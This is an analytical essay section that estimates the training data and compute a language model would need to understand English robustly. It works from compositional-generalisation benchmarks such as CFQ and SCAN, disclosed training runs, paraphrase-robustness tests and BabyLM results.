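
| Training data | Accuracy on the unseen structure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original constructions, 60% more sentences | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| Participle phrases in subjects | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| Participle phrases in objects too | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| Adjectives | 26.0% | 13.7 |
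| Relative clauses | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| Plurals | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% | 1.9 |

The first row controls for dataset size. Accuracy was 2.1% without the extra 60% of sentences, which put new words into the old constructions, so more data of the same kind did not improve accuracy. The verb tenses control for variety outside the noun phrases, and their gain of four points is well within the variation between runs.

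For this one structure, g is effectively negative, because the network needed less data to learn the task from a wider language than it would have from a narrow one. This doesn't reduce the data needed for the whole language, since the network also had to learn the added constructions. The benefit was also uneven. On SLOG, more varied training data and a different output format raised average accuracy from 28% to 48%. But for relative clauses in subjects, adding participle phrases, adjectives and plurals raised accuracy only from 0% to 2%.

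### Why wider rule sets still raised the error in \*-CFQ

These results seem to contradict \*-CFQ, where more rules meant more errors, but another experiment by Moisio and colleagues suggests how both findings can hold. They made 120 variants of SCAN, nearly all about the same size, with different numbers of verbs and verb-phrase constructions, and tested each network on a verb it had seen only on its own. With 10 extra verbs in the training data, adding 90 verb-phrase constructions raised accuracy from 3% to 14%. With 90 extra verbs, the same addition lowered accuracy from 93% to 76%.

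Variety elsewhere in the language therefore helps when a network has seen too few words of one type to recognize the type. Once it has seen enough, further constructions mainly dilute the training set. Networks in the \*-CFQ rule-scope experiment had probably seen enough, because they already made few errors on a random split and so had little to gain from variety. The related-data experiment also fits this explanation, because extra questions helped a network with 10,000 B-CFQ questions but not one with 200,000.

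The tests also measured different things. Moisio and colleagues kept the test fixed, whereas each \*-CFQ rule set came with its own test questions, which included the new constructions. To test this explanation, researchers could withhold the same construction from B-CFQ and X-CFQ and train a network on each. If variety helps, the X-CFQ network should do better on the withheld construction despite its higher average error.

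Accuracy in these SCAN variants rose with compound divergence, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. This conflicts with the CFQ results, and the explanation is similar. Suppose new constructions take up nine-tenths of a training set, so the share of every old compound falls to a tenth of what it was. Each term in the sum used to calculate divergence then shrinks by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26, and a divergence of 0.2 rises to 0.36. The test hasn't changed, and the training data still contains every combination it had before. In the splits that Keysers and colleagues made, higher divergence mostly meant that more test combinations were missing from training. A divergence target is therefore meaningful only if the variety of the training set stays about the same, and it would not if the benchmark grew into a full language.

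### A rough value of g from \*-CFQ

The \*-CFQ results also allow a rough calculation of g. X-CFQ's error plateau is about three times as high as B-CFQ's. Assume that the same gap exists while the curves are still falling, and that they fall as fast as the U-CFQ curve does on a random split between its two smallest training sizes:

```
a = log(0.014 / 0.007) / log(30,940 / 10,314) = 0.63

extra data = 3^(1 / 0.63) = 5.7 times

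g = log(5.7) / log(2.11) = 2.3
```

The 2.11 is the growth in grammar rules from B-CFQ to X-CFQ. A g of 2.3 is probably too high for English, because part of the gap may come from the fixed number of training steps. g would also fall as the variety of constructions grows, if new ones become easier to learn. But the most relevant dataset gives no support for a g of 0.

### Two combinations per value

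A g of 1 is possible if a network represents parts separately. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* considers images with two attributes, such as colour and shape, that can each take n values. Each value appears in k combinations in the training data, which therefore covers n · k of the n² possible combinations. The paper proves that k = 2 is enough for the network to generalise to all the others if its representations are linearly factored, meaning that the vector for a red square is the sum of one vector for "red" and one for "square". Increasing n from 10 to 100 then raises the number of combinations needed tenfold, from 20 to 200, while the number of possible combinations grows 100-fold, from 100 to 10,000.

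In the experiments, networks developed such representations only when the training data were highly diverse. With little diversity they relied on misleading cues, and with a moderate amount they could recognize the attributes but did not represent them as simple sums. DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained vision models, did better than chance on unseen combinations but still made errors. A g of 1 therefore describes the data needed to add a value after a network has found the right structure, which itself requires diverse training data.

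The data needed may grow much faster for a network that never finds the structure. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang et al., 2024) studies how data needs grow with a task's dimension, the number of independent ways in which its input can vary. In its theory, an ordinary network needs exponentially more examples as the dimension grows, even if the task is a sum of simple parts. A modular network, with a separate component for each part, needs a number of examples that does not depend on the dimension. No value of g can describe exponential growth, so the whole recipe would fail for the ordinary network.

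That theory treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which is a good approximation only when training barely changes the features the network uses. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks whose features barely changed during training needed exponentially more data on the Random Hierarchy Model too, while normally trained ones did not. The exponential result is therefore unlikely to apply to language models in general. It can't be dismissed entirely, because Boopathy and colleagues found similar trends in ordinary networks trained to predict sums of sine waves.

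### The estimates combined

Two results from earlier sections help narrow the range of g further. In the quantization model, learning the n most common skills takes data in proportion to n^(α+1), so g is 1.34 with α = 0.34. In the two-step pattern-matching task, the data needed grew as the number of symbols raised to a power between 2.1 and 2.3. The symbols in that task were arbitrary, so it is probably more demanding than ordinary language, in which many words behave alike.

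A range of 1 to 2 seems most plausible for a full language. A value of 0 would mean that no added feature needs extra data, which is realistic only for interchangeable words. Values above 2 come from cases where the grammar gets deeper or gains more alternatives, or from a dataset that added only a few constructions.

The next table starts from the earlier estimate of 16 billion questions for 1% error at compound divergence 0.6 and multiplies it by F^g.

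| | F = 10 | F = 100 | F = 1,000 | F = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| g = 1 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| g = 2 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Dividing every cell by 20 gives the estimates for the steeper fit, which started from 800 million questions. Dividing every cell by 60 instead gives the estimates for the shallower fit with a 5% error target.

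The base estimate comes from U-CFQ, which has 212 grammar rules, but the earlier feature ratios compare English with X-CFQ, which has 405. Those ratios must therefore be multiplied by 1.9 before use in this table. After this correction, most counts of English grammar give an F of about 12 or less, and counts of words give about 200.

The choice of F also limits the choice of g. Counting "Buddhist" and "Anglican" as two features raises F, but the second then takes almost no extra training, which lowers g. A very fine count should therefore go with a low g, and a coarse count of constructions with a higher one. The bottom right corner of the table is implausible because it combines the finest count with the highest g. If researchers could count features so that each one took the same amount of training, g would be 1 by definition, and all the uncertainty would be in F.

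The evidence favours the cells for F = 10 with g = 2 and F = 100 with g = 1. The first corresponds roughly to the syntax of English and the second to its vocabulary, and both give 1.6 trillion questions. It makes sense to take the larger of the two requirements instead of multiplying them, because the same sentences can teach both words and constructions. If understanding also includes many rarer skills, the cell for F = 1,000 with g = 1 is more realistic, at 16 trillion questions. The agreement between the first two cells is partly luck. At F = 100, the choice of g affects the estimate more than which of the two fits of the benchmark curve is used.

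Researchers could measure g for \*-CFQ directly with the seven existing rule sets. For each set, they would find how many training questions it takes for the error to reach a fixed level above all the plateaus, increasing the training steps along with the data. Plotting these question counts against the numbers of leaf and non-leaf rules would give separate exponents for words and syntax. Researchers would still have to extrapolate to English, but they would no longer have to estimate g from images, random grammars and a single ratio between two plateaus.

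## Checking the estimates against the language models that exist

The most plausible estimates so far are 1.6 trillion questions for 1% error, or 80 billion with the steeper fit of the benchmark curve. Existing language models offer a rough check, because some developers have published how much text they trained their models on, and researchers have tested how well models handle varied wording. If a model is already robust, an estimate far above the amount of data it was trained on is too high for its training method. An estimate far below that amount could still be right, because developers use as much good text as they can find and afford, which may be far more than understanding requires.

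### Training data and compute of current models

The best disclosed figures come from two technical reports. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two Chinese models, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest models in both families are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for each token. The compute rule applies to the active parameters.

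Most leading companies publish neither figure. Epoch AI estimates their models' compute from hardware, training time or benchmark scores, and labels its confidence in each estimate. The token count for Llama 3.1 in the table comes from *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026).

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Basis for the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3 × 10²² | Disclosed size and tokens |
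| K2-Horizon 375B | 24 billion | 17 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed size and tokens |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed size and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed size and tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | – | – | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, low precision |
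| Claude Opus 4 | – | – | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Grok 3 | – | – | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, high precision |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI |

The compute figures in the first four rows use the standard rule of six operations per parameter per token. They leave out reinforcement learning and other late training, and the 32B row also leaves out a shorter second stage of pretraining. When Epoch AI tried its benchmark-based method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

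Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run and finds that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run by the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But newer models don't always use more compute. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final training run used less than GPT-4.5's.

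These token counts include code, mathematics and languages other than English, and about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic. If other language models wrote much of that synthetic text, K2-Horizon also learned indirectly from text that its token count leaves out.

The disclosed figures improve one part of the estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the two larger K2-Horizon models in the table were each trained on about 700 tokens per active parameter, 35 times the Chinchilla ratio used earlier. With P = D/700, the compute rule becomes C ≈ 6 · D²/700, which gives 35 times less compute for the same amount of text.

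### Converting questions into text

In a question–query pair, the query gives the exact meaning of the question, whereas a model trained on ordinary text has to infer what sentences mean from how people use them. But ordinary text shows words in real contexts and covers many more subjects.

The simplest conversion is to count tokens. At the 50 tokens per pair assumed earlier, 1.6 trillion questions contain 80 trillion tokens. This assumes that a token of raw text is worth as much as a token in a labelled pair.

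Codex's result on CFQ suggests a much higher rate. The from-scratch network would need 47 to 260 million questions to reach the same error as Codex. If GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens replaced those questions, each question was worth between 1,200 and 6,400 tokens of text. This estimate is rough, because much of that text may not have helped with CFQ, and the total leaves out Codex's training on code.

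The next table converts several estimates to tokens, at 50 and at 1,000 tokens per question. Except where noted in the first column, the estimates use the shallower fit and a target of 1% error at compound divergence 0.6. The compute column assumes 50 tokens per question and 700 tokens per active parameter.

| Estimate | Questions | Tokens, at 50 each | Tokens, at 1,000 each | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
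| F = 100, g = 1, 5% error | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10²² |
| F = 100, g = 1, steeper fit | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| F = 100, g = 1 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| F = 1,000, g = 1 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁷ |
| F = 100, g = 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 5.5 × 10²⁹ |
| F = 10,000, g = 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 5.5 × 10³⁷ |

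At 50 tokens per question, the two fits of the main estimate give 4 and 80 trillion training tokens, and the disclosed training runs fall between them, at 5.6 to 33 trillion. The shallower fit also implies about as much compute as Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5. This agreement is weak evidence for the method, because the estimates in the table cover such a wide range that some were bound to land near a real model. It also depends on the assumed question length, since at 1,000 tokens per question the shallower fit gives almost 50 times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data.

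### How well models cope with rewording

The comparison also depends on whether existing models are robust. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed benchmark questions in ways that should not affect the answer. GPT-4o paraphrased each question by changing the words, changing the sentence structure, or rewriting it freely. Other changes added typos, split or merged words, dropped common words such as "the", put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, or inserted a persona or an emotional phrase. Of the changed questions that judges checked, 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

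The table shows the largest drop in accuracy from each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Paraphrases | Typos and other word-level changes | Symbols around the prompt | Added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
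| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 |

Of these tests, paraphrasing comes closest to measuring robustness "across arbitrary domains and syntax", and four of the five models lose half a point or less on it. The exception, GPT-5, ran with minimal reasoning and would probably do better with more. The smallest Llama model loses nothing to paraphrase but more than 20 points to stray symbols, and handling stray symbols has little to do with understanding English. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

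The low paraphrase figures may understate how much rewording affects the models, though. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o may have paraphrased the questions into more standard language, which could make them easier. Average accuracy also doesn't show answers changing from right to wrong if an equal number change from wrong to right.

To look for such changes, they split the variance in correct answers into two parts:

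Var(Y) = Var_questions(average over versions) + Average_questions(variance over versions)

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model lacks the knowledge a question requires, we would expect it to get every version wrong, and the question then adds nothing to the second term. A question that it gets right in half of the versions has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 across versions, the highest possible. The second term makes up about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. But it reflects the effects of typos and stray symbols as well as paraphrases, and each version was run only once, so some of the changes are due to chance.

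Much of this instability may come from how hard the questions are. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 24 versions of each question from six datasets. The versions varied the wording, the worked examples in the prompt and the randomness setting, among other things. A question counted as robust only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness between models and datasets.

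The models labeled film reviews as positive or negative with 95–97% accuracy, and they gave the same answer to all 24 versions of 81–94% of reviews. If a model with 96% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all 24 versions right only 0.96²⁴ = 38% of the time. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a few difficult reviews. When a model's answers to a hard physics question vary, the cause is probably its uncertainty about the physics. The study tested no closed models, so the pattern may differ for those.

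### Long calculations and long inputs

Some failures that look like poor compositional generalization have other causes. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated tasks in one prompt. This differs from "composition" in CFQ, where the parts combine into one new meaning. They used only tasks that a model had solved in all three attempts when given each one alone. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points when ten such tasks were in one prompt.

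The models had cut their reasoning short. With k tasks in the prompt, the number of reasoning tokens per task fell roughly as a power of k:

tokens per task with k tasks / tokens for the task alone ≈ kᵐ

The median value of m was −0.54, so a typical model given ten tasks spent about 29% as many tokens on each as it would on one task alone. Every task lost about the same share of its tokens, but those that needed long reasoning were the most likely to fail. Li and colleagues measured this only in open-weight models, since they could not follow Claude's reasoning in the same detail.

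Accuracy did not fall on two sets of questions that needed little reasoning, even though the models still had to read and separate all the questions in the prompt. If the models had misunderstood the language of longer prompts, accuracy should have fallen on these questions too. Putting fragile tasks into smaller groups and the rest into larger ones also restored accuracy without retraining, and used 43% fewer tokens on average than solving each task alone.

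Mathematics problems show a similar pattern. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 33–48% of problem families, depending on the model, show a "composition gap", in which the model can solve each step of a problem but not the whole. A review attributed 22–29% of these cases to grading or format errors, which leaves 24–37% of families. Qwen3 8B was then given a plan and the correct answer to every intermediate step for 18 families judged to be genuine failures, and it solved 16 of them at least once in eight attempts. The model evidently understood those problems well enough to finish them when it did not have to find and carry out every step itself.

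Long inputs cause trouble for a related reason. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses, the software that controls what input a model receives at each step and how its output is used. In the paper's main example, the Recursive Language Model, the full text stays outside the model. The model writes short programs that select pieces of the text and send them to fresh copies of itself, then combines the answers.

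They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, with and without this harness, then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In one search task, the training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two items to find, while the test texts had 2 to 4 million tokens and eight items. Without the harness, the model often did better in training, but its gains carried over poorly to longer tasks. With the harness, its performance on long tasks closely followed its performance on short ones. What it learned also transferred between subjects, such as from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems.

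Zhang and colleagues call the resulting inputs "locally in-distribution" because each call to the model contains something familiar, even though the whole task is new. On a task that requires classifying many short entries, the model's accuracy on individual entries was similarly high in the short and long versions, so it could understand the entries but had difficulty managing them. However, part of the bare model's disadvantage may be technical, since the longest inputs exceeded its normal limit and it needed an add-on to read them.

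The decomposition prompts given to Codex for CFQ relied on a similar idea. How much training data a system needs therefore depends partly on the software around the network, and a model that fails on a long task may need better software more than trillions of extra tokens.

### What a child hears

People learn language from far fewer words than any of these models do. By the age of 13, a child may have encountered about 100 million words, according to a 2017 estimate cited in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 130 million tokens. Llama 3 was trained on more than 100,000 times as many tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on about 250,000 times as many. The main estimate of 80 trillion tokens is about 600,000 times the child's total.

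The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a language model can learn from a similar amount. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 100 million words for one track and 10 million for another, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), the competition aims to find more efficient training methods and to build models similar enough to human learners that experiments on them are informative about people.

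The limit applies to the amount of distinct text, not to how often a model reads it. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that under the 2026 rules, a model in the larger track can process a billion words in total by reading the same 100 million words ten times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) adds that the standard tracks have no limit on compute. By the usual estimate of training compute, a model with 100 million parameters would use about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to process a billion words, less than a ten-millionth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total.

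*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models for the 2026 challenge that learn how to divide words into pieces. The table compares the best of them with the organisers' GPT-2 baseline. Both were trained on 100 million words, and the scores are percentages.

| Test | What the model has to do | Chance | GPT-2 baseline | Best new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair | 50 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
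| BLiMP supplement | Do the same for dialogue and questions | 50 | 65.0 | 68.7 |
| COMPS | Match objects with their properties | 50 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| EWoK | Apply basic knowledge of the world | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| PIQA | Choose a sensible way to do an everyday task | 37.5 | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| Entity tracking | Follow what happens to objects in a text | 20 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

The models learned a good deal of grammar but almost nothing that helps them follow objects through a text or judge what is plausible. This fits the finding by Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues that common-sense knowledge takes far more text to learn than grammar does. A typical 13-year-old would find most of these tests easy.

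Children can master a language from about 100 million words, so learning English doesn't inherently require reading trillions. The much larger totals for networks must come mostly from how we train them and from everything else we want them to know. But a child also sees and handles the things people talk about, gets replies, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Nobody knows how many words of text those advantages are worth, so the child's 100 million words can't simply replace the estimate for a network that learns only from text.

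### Which estimates survive

All the estimates in the conversion table are far higher than what a learner must need to understand English. Whether they are accurate for current training methods has to be judged by a stated test of robustness.

Llama 3.1 70B provides the clearest test because we know roughly how much data it was trained on. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and paraphrasing the benchmark questions did not lower its average accuracy. If robustness means coping with such paraphrases, current methods need at most about 15 trillion tokens. At 50 tokens per question, this limit rules out the shallower fit with F = 100 and g = 1, and everything below it in the table. The estimate in the last row is 5 million times too high, which no reasonable change to the number of tokens per question could correct.

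The result changes under a stricter test. Typos and other word-level changes lower the score of every model in the *Brittlebench* table by more than 6 points, so none would meet a standard that allows a loss of 5 points. If robust understanding includes handling messy text, these results don't rule out the higher estimates. They also don't show that more data is the remedy, since training on misspelt text might fix the problem with much less data and compute.

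The lower estimates, 1.3 and 4 trillion tokens, are compatible with everything above. BabyLM results suggest that 100 million words are too few for current methods, and Llama's results suggest that 15 trillion tokens are enough to handle paraphrases. The amount of data needed for that limited kind of robustness could lie almost anywhere between the two, which is a roughly 100,000-fold range.

Existing models also can't test the estimates' prediction of 1% error on combinations as unfamiliar as those at compound divergence 0.6. As with CFQ, pretraining may already have made the combinations in a paraphrase familiar, and nobody can check this without the training text. Loss-based forecasts are just as hard to check. Epoch AI's default estimate of 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP is 4,000 times Grok 4's total, and it is for producing text that readers can't distinguish from a scientist's, which is a different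 goal from understanding.

K2-Horizon allows a better test because its developers released the pretraining data and between 36 and 70 saved versions of each model from different points in training. Researchers could run the same paraphrase tests on each version to find how many training tokens it takes before rewording stops affecting the results. Four of the models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, so comparing them would also show how much model size matters. Researchers could also search the training text for pairs of words or constructions that never occur together, then write test questions that combine them. This would apply CFQ's controlled comparison to a model trained on ordinary text, although the synthetic part of the data would make it harder to tell how much human-written English the model had needed.
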